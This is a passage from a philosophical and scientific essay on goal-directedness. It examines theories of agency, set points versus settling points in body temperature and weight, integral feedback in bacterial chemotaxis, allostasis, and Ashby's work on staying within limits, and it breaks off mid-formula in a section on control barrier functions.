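The biologist Ernst Mayr called a process "teleomatic" if natural laws alone bring it to its end, as with the ball, and "teleonomic" if a program directs it. For organisms, he had in mind a genetic program that natural selection has produced and that cells follow as they develop. Requiring a program excludes the tanks, but it is hard to find one in an old-fashioned thermostat, in which a metal strip bends as it cools and closes the heating circuit. We could count as a program any structure that a designer or natural selection has shaped to produce a result. But then the ball would be excluded because of its history, whereas Nagel wanted goal-directedness to depend on how a system is organised now.

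Lee and McShea set aside the search for a dividing line and measure persistence and plasticity instead. They define persistence as how much more likely than chance something is to move toward the goal after a disturbance. Their measure of plasticity compares how much the path lengthens as the starting point gets further from the goal with how much it would lengthen if the thing always went straight there. They applied both measures to *E. coli* moving up a chemical gradient and to a person following a heat gradient, and found that persistence and plasticity seem to vary partly independently.

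These measures are useful for comparing bacteria, but not for deciding what is an agent. A ball that sinks through honey straight to the bottom of a bowl would score very well on both, and a bacterium that keeps tumbling into random directions would score worse. Lee and McShea don't claim that the measures identify agents, since they intend them for systems that people already agree are goal-directed.

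Nagel's marks can also exclude too much, because they refer to outcomes that the system achieves. Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing ever emerges. Its behaviour fits the goal of catching a bird as well as it fits the goal of catching a mouse. Considering what the cat would do if a mouse appeared doesn't tell us which it is waiting for, because it would pounce on the mouse but might well pounce on a small bird too. According to Lee and McShea, Ehring objected that Nagel requires a system to be capable of the adjustments that would achieve its goal. People who tried to square the circle with compasses and a straightedge had a goal but no such capacity, because the construction is impossible.

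Tugby concludes that the most obvious repairs either face counterexamples or become empty. He suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property of certain complex systems, perhaps a kind of power, that we cannot define in other terms. This would explain why the definitions keep failing, but it does little to help us decide whether the thermostat has the property.

### The beetle and the sky

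Babcock and McShea keep the two marks and ask what arrangement produces them. According to their field theory, a goal-directed thing is an entity guided by a larger structure that surrounds it, called a "field". Gravity guides a rock down a well, and a chemical gradient guides a bacterium toward food. They accept that the rock is minimally goal-directed, so examples like the ball in the bowl don't count against their theory. Such things lack agency, which requires something more.

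The main example is a dung beetle that must get its ball of dung away from the pile before another beetle steals it. It has to hold a straight course, because if it circles it may come back to the thieves. It climbs over stones and pushes through grass, and after each detour it resumes its course using the pattern of polarised light in the sky. When Dacke and colleagues fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view upward, the beetles could no longer navigate away from the pile.

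Babcock and McShea argue that the beetle's brain, though necessary, could not have provided this guidance alone. A built-in map would fail whenever it did not match the ground, and a fixed sequence of steps would fail the first time the beetle stumbled. The sky is available wherever the beetle ends up, so the beetle can use it to correct mistakes that neither a map nor a fixed sequence could anticipate.

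This shows that the beetle needs the sky, but not that the sky sets its direction. Two beetles can leave the same pile in opposite directions under the same sky, so something about each beetle must account for the difference. Babcock and McShea mention neurons whose activity correlates with "celestial snapshots". If a snapshot stores how the sky looks when the beetle faces the right way, it is a reference, and the light supplies the measurement to compare with it. In that case, the shield removes the measurement but leaves the reference in place. A thermostat with a broken sensor would also fail to hold its room at 20 degrees, but we wouldn't conclude that the air had been setting the temperature. A feedback theorist would therefore also expect the result of the shield experiment.

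### Agency as control from within

Babcock and McShea call a goal-directed thing an agent to the extent that the fields guiding it lie inside it. They compare two swimmers moving away from the shore. A rip current carries one out, however hard he swims against it. The other swims out to escape some noisy children, and her wish for quiet guides the motor centres in her brain, which guide her muscles. Both are goal-directed, but only the second moves away from the shore as an agent.

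The theory doesn't restrict agency to living things. A hurricane has some agency because its large rotating flow of air guides the formation of the eye and the wall of cloud around it. More surprisingly, Babcock and McShea hold that a bacterium has more agency without a food gradient than in one, because nothing outside it is influencing its direction. In a gradient, the bacterium alternates between straight runs and random tumbles, and its runs are longer when the food is getting more concentrated. Without a gradient, it still runs and tumbles but has no overall direction. Likewise, the beetle whose view of the sky is blocked has more agency than the one that gets away. Babcock and McShea welcome this result and summarise it as "Agency means doing what you want, not what you should". In their view, organisms do best when they give up some agency to make use of their surroundings.

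The consequence follows from their definition of control, under which A controls B only if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B. A person who throws dice causes them to land as they do but doesn't control the result. By this standard, a road controls a driver who can see it, since she turns when it bends. In thick fog the road no longer controls her, so she would have more agency there, other things being equal. Most of us would think she had less, because she can no longer keep the car where she wants it. The definition also misses a difference between the rip current and the light in the sky. The current pushes the swimmer, while the light affects the beetle's path only because the beetle uses it to steer.

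Babcock and McShea could reply that they are measuring where the control of a movement comes from, not whether the organism gets where it wants to go. "Agency" can mean this, but that meaning weakens the connection between being an agent and pursuing a target. They hold that all agents are goal-directed, and they reconcile this with the aimless bacterium by locating the relevant goal-directedness inside it, in parts such as the flagellum that larger structures guide. The bacterium as a whole can then be an agent while it isn't heading toward anything.

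### What must we add to a target?

Nahas finds that the older criticisms of cybernetics share the idea that a goal has to belong to an agent. The critics disagree about what makes a goal someone's own.

Taylor explained purposeful behaviour by what the agent wants and what the agent believes will bring it about. He gave this account in his rejoinder to Rosenblueth and Wiener, who had complained that he criticised their account of purpose without offering his own. He admitted that they had a point. He understood desire and belief broadly. If a chair collapses under a man, for example, the man believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. This account handles the knight seeking the Grail well, because someone can want the Grail whether or not it exists. It is less helpful with bacteria, unless we understand "desire" so broadly that the thermostat may have desires too.

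Jonas adds need, which works better for bacteria but worse for the knight. Babcock and McShea add an internal hierarchy of control, which requires neither beliefs nor needs, so they can include hurricanes.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, look instead at how an action begins and ends. The system must start an action in relation to a goal and adjust it along the way, as a feedback controller does. It must also end the action in a way that makes sense, by registering success and moving on, by persisting because the goal is still unmet, or by coherently giving up. The thermostat set to 40 degrees persists but has no way of giving up, whereas the knight can decide that he has searched long enough and go home.

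Nahas thinks that starting with a target and then looking for what else an agent needs is the wrong order. If every goal must belong to an agent, then having a goal cannot be what makes something an agent. He holds that agents are systems that pursue a way of life, and that machines have functions only because agents make and use them. But he explains a way of life as many goal-directed activities that fit together over an organism's life cycle. His account is circular unless we can recognise those activities as goal-directed before we know that the organism is an agent.

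## Do living bodies regulate themselves by set points?

Physiology should be the easiest place to defend the view that organisms pursue targets. A person's deep body temperature stays near 37 °C in winter and summer, and most adults' weight changes little from month to month. The physiologist Walter Cannon called this steadiness of the body's internal conditions homeostasis, and textbooks often explain it with set points. But the bath with the open drain also keeps a steady level, so steadiness alone doesn't show that the body stores a target value. To find out whether it does, we have to look at how the body responds when something pushes a variable away from its usual level, and at the mechanism where biologists know it.

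### Body temperature

In the 1960s several physiologists, including James Hardy and Harold Hammel, used control theory from engineering to explain how mammals keep their temperature steady. In the version that became standard, a single controller in the hypothalamus (a small region at the base of the brain) compares body temperature with a reference and controls every response, including shivering, sweating and changes in blood flow to the skin. Experimenters had found that some hypothalamic neurons change their firing rate with temperature while others don't, and the steady ones looked like a natural source for the reference signal.

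Hammel held that the body can adjust this set point, and fever is the best illustration. Someone who has just cycled up a hill and someone in the first hours of influenza may both have a temperature of 38 °C, but the cyclist sweats while the patient shivers and asks for another blanket. If infection has raised the patient's set point to 39.5 °C, she is 1.5 degrees too cold. When the set point falls again, she is too hot and sweats. In *Adjustable set point*, Cabanac (2006) argues that physiologists who abandon the set point make the concepts of fever and its opposite, anapyrexia, useless, presumably because nothing would then distinguish a fever from ordinary overheating.

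In *Revisiting concepts of thermal physiology*, Mitchell, Fuller and colleagues keep the term "set point" but deny that the body works to reach any target temperature. Part of their reason is the same as the reason the heated room stayed at 18.5 degrees. Suppose the cyclist's muscles add 400 watts of heat, and that sweating starts at 37.0 °C and removes 500 watts for every degree above that. His temperature settles at 37.8 °C, where sweating removes all 400 watts. People who are used to hot climates sweat more for each degree, and if the cyclist's sweating removed 800 watts per degree, his temperature would settle at 37.5 °C.

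According to Mitchell and colleagues, the system works toward thermal equilibrium, in which the body neither gains nor loses heat. This account is incomplete, because a corpse in a cool room also reaches thermal equilibrium. A living mammal reaches it at a different temperature, and a set point might explain the difference. A proportional controller can contain a reference that it never reaches, as with the dial in the heated room.

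The evidence against a single controller is more damaging. Romanovsky (2007) argues in *Thermoregulation* that each response has its own loop, with separate sensors, nerve pathways and threshold. The single controller was supposed to be in the preoptic area of the hypothalamus. Rats need that area intact for involuntary responses such as producing extra heat, but Almeida and colleagues found in six different tests that rats don't need it to seek out warmth or cold. If the preoptic area held the only comparison between actual and desired temperature, damage to it should have abolished both kinds of response.

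It is also unclear which temperature the set point would be a value of. Experimenters can trigger the full range of involuntary responses in mammals by heating or cooling the hypothalamus by about 1 degree, which suggests that its own temperature is the regulated one. Yet Mitchell and colleagues report that in freely moving pigs it often drifts by a degree without any apparent response. Many physiologists now treat the input as a mixture,

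w × (core temperature) + (1 − w) × (skin temperature),

where the weight w differs from one response to another. Behaviour depends heavily on the skin, and sweating depends more on the core. Suppose the core is at 37 °C and the skin at 33 °C. A response with a w of 0.9 then registers 36.6 degrees, while one with a w of 0.5 registers 35. If each response regulates a different mixture, there is no one variable for the single set point to apply to.

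Separate loops can still look coordinated, because they all affect the same body. Widening the blood vessels of the skin uses no water, and it starts at a lower temperature than sweating does. If it gets rid of enough heat, the body never becomes warm enough to sweat. The two thresholds are enough to produce this sequence, so no central planner is needed to choose the method that saves water.

On this account, infection causes a fever by raising the thresholds of several loops. The patient at 38 °C shivers because the threshold for shivering is now above 38. A single chemical signal could raise all the thresholds at once. Similarly, if an electricity company could turn up every thermostat in a block of flats, all the flats would get warmer, even though no single thermostat controlled the block. Ordinary fever therefore fits both theories. This account also answers Cabanac's worry, because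 the thresholds have risen in a fever but not in the overheated cyclist.

The theories differ on whether thresholds can move independently. Romanovsky's example is endotoxin shock, a severe reaction to bacterial toxin. The brain temperature at which the animal starts producing extra heat falls by about 2 degrees, while the temperature at which its tail vessels widen falls by a few tenths of a degree at most. Moving a single set point should shift both thresholds by the same amount. Defenders of the single set point reply that an animal in shock has to keep its vessels narrow to maintain its blood pressure, so it can't widen them to cool itself. That is a fair reply to this one example, but Romanovsky answers that the thresholds have still moved independently, whatever the purpose, and that they do so in other conditions too.

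In rodents, two brain areas seem to help produce the extra heat of fever but not the extra heat that the animals generate in the cold. This further supports his view, because if fever only raised the set point of a single controller, a feverish animal should warm itself through the same brain pathway as a cold one.

Body temperature as a whole therefore looks like a return state. It settles where heat gained equals heat lost, a level Romanovsky proposes calling the "balance point". The thresholds are closer to stored references, since each response grows with the distance from its threshold, and a threshold can shift while the rest of the loop stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues call these thresholds set points and point out that Hammel defined the term this way in 1965, before he wrote of a reference signal for the whole system. But a sweating threshold works in only one direction, since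 nothing in the sweating loop responds when the body is too cold. Neither warming nor cooling responses are active between the highest threshold for warming and the lowest for cooling, so for small changes the body has something like a permitted region.

### Body weight

The set-point theory of weight goes back to Kennedy, who suggested in 1953 that fat produces a signal that the brain compares with a target level of fatness. The theory gained support in 1994, when researchers discovered leptin, a hormone that fat cells release and that acts on the hypothalamus. People with mutations that disable the leptin gene eat enormous amounts and become severely obese.

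People's weight also seems too stable to be an accident. Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues (2011), in *Set points, settling points and some alternative models*, estimate that a 45-year-old man in western Europe uses 5,180 megajoules of energy a year. If he gains a typical half a kilogram in that time, he has eaten only 13.8 megajoules more than he used, a surplus of 0.27 per cent, or roughly one cup of coffee with milk a day. Many people have concluded that the body must contain an extraordinarily precise controller.

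The settling-point theory explains the same stability without a set point. Speakman and colleagues compare body fat to a lake fed by rain, whose level settles as the bath's does. A heavier body uses more energy, as a deeper lake loses more water. Suppose a man weighs 70 kilograms and both eats and uses 12 megajoules a day. If he cuts his food to 9 megajoules, he loses weight, and he uses less energy as he gets lighter. He would stop losing weight at 52.5 kilograms if his energy use were strictly proportional to his weight. If he then went back to eating 12 megajoules, he would return to 70 kilograms, and an observer might think his body had been defending that weight.

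The two theories make different predictions about how the body regains lost weight. In a pure settling-point system, energy use depends only on the body's current state, and food intake doesn't respond to lost weight. The Minnesota Experiment, which Ancel Keys and colleagues published in 1950, is evidence against the pure settling-point model. Volunteers of normal weight lost about a quarter of their body weight on a very low-calorie diet. Once they could eat freely, they regained weight faster than a return to their old habits would explain. A later analysis found that their overeating depended partly on how much fat they had lost and, to a lesser extent, on how much lean tissue they had lost.

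In 1995, Leibel, Rosenbaum and Hirsch tested whether energy use changes with body weight. They studied 41 people in a research hospital, 18 obese and 23 who had never been obese. Rockefeller University's *Rockefeller Researchers Find Evidence That Weight Change in Humans Affects Metabolism* describes how dietitians used a liquid diet to hold the volunteers steady at each new weight, with food and exercise under strict control. The researchers measured energy use at the volunteers' usual weight and again after they had lost 10 to 20 per cent of it or gained 10 per cent. They divided the results by each person's fat-free mass, so that having less lean tissue would not by itself count as a slower metabolism.

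| Change in daily energy use, in kilocalories per kilogram of fat-free mass | Never obese | Obese |
|---|---|---|
| At 10 per cent or more below usual weight | −6 (± 3) | −8 (± 5) |
| At 10 per cent above usual weight | +9 (± 7) | +8 (± 4) |

For someone with 50 kilograms of fat-free mass, a drop of 6 kilocalories per kilogram comes to 300 kilocalories a day, about the energy in a small meal. The drop after weight loss was split about equally between energy used at rest and energy used in activity, while nearly all of the rise after weight gain came from activity. The effect persisted in people who had held their new weight for up to 16 weeks.

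The fall in energy use at a reduced weight could be partly passive, because a person who has lost fat carries less weight on each kilogram of lean tissue, but it is unlikely to be entirely so. In *Low-dose leptin reverses skeletal muscle, autonomic, and neuroendocrine adaptations*, Rosenbaum, Goldsmith and colleagues (2005) attribute the fall largely to muscles working more efficiently, and they found that small doses of the hormone leptin reversed this adaptation. If the muscles had changed only because they had less to carry, leptin should not have changed them back. The body seems to respond to the loss of fat through the resulting drop in leptin, which fat produces.

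That is more than a lake does, but it doesn't establish a stored target for fatness. Speakman and colleagues describe a model by de Castro and Plunkett in which many factors influence how much a person eats. Physiological factors respond to what the person has eaten, while environmental ones, such as portion size, do not. The model contains no set point for weight. When de Castro doubled one environmental factor in a simulation, weight fluctuated and then settled 7 per cent higher. The model also predicts that someone who loses weight will overeat until they regain it, so it reproduces the main result of the Minnesota Experiment without comparing the person's weight with anything.

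The strongest evidence against a fixed set point is that so many people have become fatter since the 1980s. Weight also varies with social class, marriage and hours of television. A supporter can say that these things raise the set point, but Speakman and colleagues object that it is then no longer "set". They also point out that obese people already produce plenty of leptin, and that leptin injections reduce weight much less than the theory predicts.

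The dual intervention point model replaces the target with two boundaries. The body works to gain weight below the lower boundary and to lose weight above the upper one. Between them, physiological control is weak or absent, and a person's weight depends largely on food and surroundings. Speakman and colleagues distinguish this from a set point with some tolerance around it, because the model has no target in the middle and the body regulates the two boundaries independently. The distance between the boundaries could be large and could differ between people.

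The 1995 results limit how far apart the two boundaries can have been for those volunteers. On average, their bodies resisted both a 10 per cent gain and a 10 to 20 per cent loss. If each kind of resistance began at a boundary, a typical volunteer's boundaries were less than about 30 per cent of body weight apart, with the usual weight between them. This applies to the obese volunteers too, so their boundaries must either have been high from the start or have moved up as they gained weight. Changes this large can't show whether the body has two boundaries or one target. To find out, researchers would need to test whether it also resists a change of 2 or 3 per cent.

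Biologists have not settled whether the body regulates its weight by a set point. *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* reports no consensus on how the body controls weight, and a later review by Speakman and Hall, *Models of body weight and fatness regulation*, compares seven models, including one in which regulation around a reference point is an illusion. Wirtshafter and Davis argued in 1977 that a set point for weight would have to be a process in the nervous system, so only finding that process would justify believing in a set point. Forty years later, according to SSIB's *Ingestive Classics*, nobody had found it. The evidence supports a return state that the body actively defends, and perhaps a permitted region, but not yet a stored reference.

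### How bacteria adapt exactly

Biologists know the mechanism in bacteria well enough to write an equation for it. *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating several thin filaments. When they all turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a run. When some of them reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, then sets off in a new direction. The cell moves toward sugar by tumbling less often while the sugar concentration is rising. This is an example of chemotaxis, or movement guided by chemicals.

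Receptors on the cell's surface control the tumbling. An active receptor sets off reactions that make the filaments reverse, and sugar makes receptors less active. If someone stirs sugar evenly into the water, tumbling becomes rare at first but returns to its old rate within minutes, although the sugar is still there. Biologists call this exact adaptation, and it is useful because receptors that stayed inactive in sugary water could not respond to even more sugar ahead.

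The cell adapts by altering the receptors. One enzyme attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, at a steady rate V. A second enzyme removes them, but only from active receptors, so its rate is W·A, where A is the fraction of receptors that are active. If m is the average number of methyl groups on a receptor, then

dm/dt = V − W·A.

More methyl groups make a receptor more active, which closes the loop. The number m stops changing only when V = W·A, so the steady activity is A = V/W regardless of the amount of sugar. Sugar affects how many methyl groups the receptors need to reach that activity.

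Suppose V is 0.03 methyl groups per second and W is 0.1, so that 30 per cent of the receptors are active at rest. Someone adds sugar, and activity drops to 10 per cent. The second enzyme now removes only 0.01 methyl groups per second, so each receptor gains 0.02 per second. If every extra methyl group raises activity by 10 percentage points, the receptors return to 30 per cent once each has gained two. Most of the recovery takes a few minutes. The two extra methyl groups stay on for as long as the sugar remains.

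We can rewrite the equation as dm/dt = W(V/W − A). The methylation level therefore adds up past differences between V/W and the actual activity, just as the integral term in the heated room added up past shortfalls in temperature. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* reports that in 2000 Yi and colleagues traced exact adaptation to integral feedback.

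The result holds only if m itself affects neither enzyme's rate. Suppose methyl groups also fell off by themselves, at a rate of 0.001·m. Resting activity would then be 28 per cent in water where receptors carry two methyl groups and 26 per cent where they carry four, so the cell would adapt well but not exactly. Real cells may often be like this. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that strictly perfect adaptation is extremely rare and that coming close may be good enough.

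Alon and colleagues tested the idea in 1999 by changing enzyme levels in living cells. Cells with different levels had different resting tumbling rates and took different times to adapt, but each population still returned to its own resting rate after a dose of attractant. The equation predicts all three results. More of the first enzyme means a larger V, which raises V/W. A larger V also speeds up recovery from a large dose, because methylation rises at a rate of nearly V when almost no receptors are active. The experiment is also evidence against some rival explanations. A cell could adapt without feedback if sugar suppressed the receptors by one route and reactivated them by a slower one, but the two effects would have to cancel exactly, and changing the enzyme levels would probably prevent that.

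V/W seems best read as a stored reference, provided that a system can store a value as a ratio of two rates. The system has the features that made a stored reference worth distinguishing from a return state. The gap between V/W and the actual activity exists as a physical quantity, the net rate at which receptors gain methyl groups, and this rate drives the correction. Changing the enzymes shifts the resting activity, but changing the sugar does not. However, no molecule in the cell holds the number 0.3, and no separate part corresponds to the scratch on the modified governor's spindle, because changing V alters both the resting activity and the speed of recovery.

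This reference is for receptor activity, though, and a bacterium doesn't swim in order to keep 30 per cent of its receptors active. Its receptor activity is away from the reference whenever it is successfully climbing a sugar gradient. Suppose its methylation has to rise by 0.01 per second to keep up with the sugar. Then V − W·A equals 0.01, and activity stays at 20 per cent for as long as the climb lasts. It returns to 30 per cent when the sugar stops increasing. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) make the general point in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that a cell's own swimming can keep its sensors away from their resting state.

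The cell also has no set point for sugar. *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology* explains that *E. coli* responds to relative changes in concentration, so going from 10 units to 11 has about the same effect as going from 100 to 110. No concentration counts as enough, at least within the receptors' working range. If the cell's swimming has a target, it is a ranking in which more sugar is better. The controller inside the cell does have a set point, which allows the cell to search for sugar without a target concentration.

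Some bacteria may work differently. Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues (2011) note in *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network* that most species have several versions of the *E. coli* proteins and more complicated pathways, and some bacteria also steer by the state of their own metabolism.

### Set points that move in advance

In 1988 Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer proposed allostasis as a broader alternative to homeostasis. They observed that many regulated variables change before the body needs them to. According to *Stratodynamics*, for example, the hormone cortisol rises before a person wakes, blood pressure rises before exertion, and the sight of food can start the release of insulin before any sugar from the meal reaches the blood. Sterling later argued that allostasis should replace homeostasis, because set points are not constant and the body doesn't wait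 for errors before it acts. Critics replied, according to *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement*, that Cannon had never claimed set points were constant, and some doubted that the new word added anything.

These examples differ in kind. Insulin that arrives early keeps blood sugar closer to its usual level after a meal. The response comes sooner, but the level it maintains need not have changed. Similarly, a householder who lights the stove before a cold night is still trying to keep the room at 20 degrees. Blood pressure before a race is different because the regulated variable itself moves to a new value.

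Whether a response counts as anticipation can depend on which variable we take the body to be regulating. When someone steps into the snow, blood vessels in the skin narrow before core temperature drops. If the body regulates only core temperature, the cooling skin has triggered the response in advance, but if it regulates a mixture of core and skin temperature, that mixture has already fallen and the response is an ordinary correction. Physiologists have described it both ways, and Romanovsky admits to having done so himself in different papers. Mitchell (2025) reports that most experts consider negative feedback the dominant mechanism of temperature control, although some think it is too slow to explain how quickly animals respond.

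A set point can change over time. A thermostat with a timer, for example, might be set to 17 degrees at night and 20 from six in the morning. But we need evidence for the set point other than the variable it is supposed to explain. Otherwise, we could take any record of someone's blood pressure over a day and say that the set point at each moment was whatever the pressure was, and that the body followed it perfectly. No record could count against that claim, so it would explain nothing.

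We can avoid this by disturbing the variable. If someone opens a window at three in the morning, the thermostat with the timer brings the room back to 17, and if someone opens it at seven, back to 20. Fever passes a test of this kind, because a feverish patient who is warmer than usual still shivers when her temperature is below the new level. The resting activity of bacterial receptors passes a stricter test, because biologists can predict from a change in the enzymes which way it will move. To test blood pressure before a race, we would have to lower the waiting runner's pressure and see whether it went back to the raised level.

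Claims about set points for body weight have weaker support. If a man gains five kilograms after his wedding and we say that marriage raised his set point, the gain is our only evidence. Finding that his body resisted a return to his old weight would be better evidence that something had changed, but it would not show that his body stores a reference weight. De Castro's model has no stored reference, yet it also resists a return to the old weight. Still, Speakman and colleagues go too far in saying that a set point that responds to marriage is not a set point. To support the claim that marriage raised the man's set point, we would need a way to measure it that doesn't rely on his weight.

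Some theorists would explain the moving set points by higher-level goals. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* holds that an animal that expects to meet an enemy temporarily changes the set points for its hormones and circulation, so that it will be ready to fight or run. Powers proposed this kind of arrangement, in which one loop's output is another loop's set point. The target view then still holds, as long as the higher goal is definite enough for us to predict which way the lower set points will move. Supplying the muscles with oxygen during a fight meets that condition. Survival is too vague, because almost any blood pressure that doesn't kill the animal is compatible with it. Survival is also a strange candidate for the highest set point, because it gives the animal limits to stay within and no particular value to return to.

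## Can a system act to stay within limits without aiming at a point inside them?

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, from whom Yin takes the idea of essential variables, based a general theory of behaviour on the limits an organism must stay within to survive.

### Ashby's essential variables

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) calls a form of behaviour adaptive if it keeps an animal's essential variables within their limits. The animal survives as long as none of them leaves those limits. Essential variables matter to survival and are so closely linked that a large change in one sooner or later leads to large changes in the rest. Systolic blood pressure is one, since a man whose pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 will soon be dead. Hair length is not, since cutting his hair from four inches to one is a trivial change.

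A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may sniff at it, stalk it or walk into it. An experienced cat lies where its skin is neither too hot nor too cold, moving back when the fire flares up and closer when it burns low. By Ashby's definition, which doesn't mention a best temperature, the cat has adapted because it now keeps its skin temperature within limits.

Ashby does not always distinguish staying within limits from returning to a point, though. He calls a system's path stable, relative to some region, if it never leaves that region. But one of his examples of stability is a guinea pig that runs back to its hole whenever someone puts it on the lawn, so it has a particular place to reach. A guinea pig that wandered all over the lawn and never left it would also satisfy the definition.

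The same ambiguity appears in two passages from his later textbook, reproduced on a blog about logic. *Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems • Selection 5* (2019) gives the desired condition of a heated water bath as any temperature between 36 and 37 °C, while *Regulation In Biological Systems* (2019) says the perfect thermostat would hold the temperature constant at the desired level. If only the range matters, a bath that drifts between 36 and 37 °C is already perfect, and holding it at 36.5 °C would not improve it.

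### Limits are easier to keep than points

Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he proves in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, shows why the difference matters. Suppose a regulator meets one of D possible disturbances and chooses one of R possible responses, and the two together determine the outcome. Suppose also that, for any fixed response, different disturbances produce different outcomes. Each outcome can then result from at most R disturbances, one for each response, so the D disturbances must produce at least D/R different outcomes. If we measure variety as the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses.

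For example, suppose a current carries a ferry downstream by a whole number of metres from 0 to 11, and the pilot can correct by 0, 4 or 8 metres. With twelve disturbances and three responses, the ferry must have at least four possible landing positions. The pilot can keep it to four by always landing 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres downstream of a certain post. If passengers can get off at any of those positions, three corrections are enough, but he would need twelve to land at the post every time.

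In Ashby's version, a regulator succeeds if every outcome falls in the acceptable set, so two different values of the essential variables can both be successes. A regulator with few responses may therefore be able to keep these variables within limits but not hold them at a single value. A later summary, *The Law of Requisite Variety*, obscures this by treating regulation as imperfect whenever two disturbances lead to two different values.

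Ashby nevertheless finds it convenient to describe every target as keeping something constant. A searchlight that follows an aircraft swings through a wide range of angles, but the angle between its beam and the aircraft stays at zero. We could redescribe the ferry in the same way by recording only whether it landed within the four metres. The answer would be constant, always yes, even though the ferry kept landing in different places.

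### The homeostat

Ashby also built a machine, the homeostat, that could learn to keep its variables within limits without anyone working out the right connections beforehand. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet and an output current proportional to the magnet's distance from its central position. The currents turned the other magnets, so every unit affected every other. In each unit, a rotary switch could set the strength and direction of an incoming effect. Ashby took the switch settings from a table of random numbers. The four switches had 25 positions each, which gave 390,625 combinations.

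Under some combinations the magnets settled, while under others the slightest movement grew. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and its switch stepped to new positions until the magnet came back within bounds.

In one test, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and reversed the connection, so that the magnet ran away from the centre. The first new switch position happened to bring it back. When he reversed the connection again, three positions failed before a fourth succeeded. In another test, he joined two magnets with a glass fibre, which he had not thought of doing when he built the machine. The magnets became unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached a combination that made the magnets stable. When he took the fibre away, the machine became unstable again.

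An ordinary automatic pilot cannot recover if a mechanic connects it to the ailerons backwards. It will make every roll worse until the aeroplane crashes. Ashby points out that a homeostat connected backwards would make the roll worse only until it reached a limit, and would then try other connections.

The switches respond only to a limit. If some combination held a magnet steady at 30 degrees, the relay would stay open, just as it does at zero. But the homeostat still has a return state, because once the switches have found a stable combination, the magnets go back to the centre and resist any push away from it. So a search that responds only to limits can produce a system that returns to a point. Moving the relay's threshold from 45 degrees to 40 would change when the search begins, but it wouldn't move the centre.

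### Being right and not being wrong

The homeostat finds a good combination by rejecting bad ones. In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, the anthropologist Bateson (1972) argues that all cybernetic explanation has this negative form. We usually explain a billiard ball's movement by what hit it. In a cybernetic explanation, we consider what else could have happened and look for what ruled it out, which Bateson calls a "restraint". If a monkey at a typewriter produces meaningful prose, we should look for something that blocks or deletes the wrong letters. Bateson's classic example is natural selection, since animals that could not survive left no descendants.

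Bateson then asks whether a rat that has learned a maze knows the right path or only knows how to avoid the wrong ones. He thinks the answer depends on the level of the choice. Someone writing the word "many" may have had to reject "few" and "several", but she doesn't then have to reject the letter K as she spells it, because she knows how to spell "many". Avoiding mistakes at one level can therefore coexist with positive knowledge at a lower one.

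Bateson's account gives the limits view less support than it might seem to, because restraints can leave just one possibility, as when the shape and colours of the neighbouring pieces of a jigsaw exclude every piece but one. Bateson also explains an engine's constant speed by restraints. We could likewise describe a thermostat that holds a room at exactly 20 degrees by the temperatures it excludes, so the difference between staying within limits and aiming at a point depends on how much the restraints leave open.

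In 1991 Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch contrasted a prescriptive view of evolution, on which whatever is not allowed is forbidden, with a proscriptive view, on which whatever is not forbidden is allowed. They held that natural selection is proscriptive, because it discards organisms that cannot survive and reproduce but does not pick out a best way of living. The same contrast applies to norms. A recipe for a guest's dinner is prescriptive, while a list of her allergies is proscriptive and leaves the cook free to make anything without those ingredients.

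This is a plausible account of selection, but it doesn't show that the surviving organisms regulate themselves proscriptively. A cook told only about the diners' allergies may still follow a recipe to the gram. To tell whether a system only stays within limits or also aims at a point inside them, we have to look at how it behaves between the limits.

### Acting before the limit

The homeostat can afford to reach its limit before it responds, whereas an animal that looked for food only when it had no energy left would die on the way. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed a theory of what such a system must do instead. If K is the set of permitted states, its viability kernel is the set of starting points from which the system can stay in K for ever:

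Viab(K) = {x₀ in K : some available course of action keeps x(t) in K at all later times}.

Suppose an animal spends one unit of energy per step, whether it walks or rests, and can refill its reserve at a food source d steps away. It stays alive while its reserve e is at least zero, so K is the set of states in which e ≥ 0. The viability kernel contains only the states in which e ≥ d, because the animal needs at least one unit for each step to the food. An animal that is six steps away with five units is still alive, but its reserve will fall below zero before it can eat, whatever it does.

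If the animal has ten units, it has four to spare. It can rest for four steps or walk two steps further from the food, since each step away uses one unit and adds another to the trip back. After that it must go straight to the food. The kernel doesn't determine how the animal uses the four spare units. One policy Aubin studied is to keep the controls unchanged until the system would otherwise leave the kernel.

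The reserve level at which the animal has to head for food depends on how far away the food is. Six units are just enough at a distance of six steps and plenty at a distance of one. The animal could respond to the difference between its reserve and its distance, or follow a cruder rule, such as keeping its reserve at 20 units or more and staying within 20 steps of food. The kernel specifies which states are safe, and many different mechanisms could keep an animal in them.

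One of those mechanisms may be a set point for a different variable. Bateson remarks that the controls in a biological system must respond to variables that are not themselves harmful. Excess carbon dioxide, which is relatively harmless, makes us breathe faster before we run dangerously short of oxygen. A diver who learns to ignore this signal risks running out of oxygen. If the breathing reflex holds carbon dioxide near a reference value, then the body keeps oxygen above a safe limit by aiming at a particular level of carbon dioxide. So the existence of a limit that an animal must not cross doesn't show that its body contains no targets.

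### A room with two limits

Engineers have a more direct way of building a controller that keeps to limits. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) contrasts stability, which involves driving a system to a point or a set, with safety, which only requires the system not to leave a set. Let h(x) be the system's margin of safety, which is positive inside the limits, zero at the edge and negative outside. The controller must ensure that

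dh/dt ≥ −γh,

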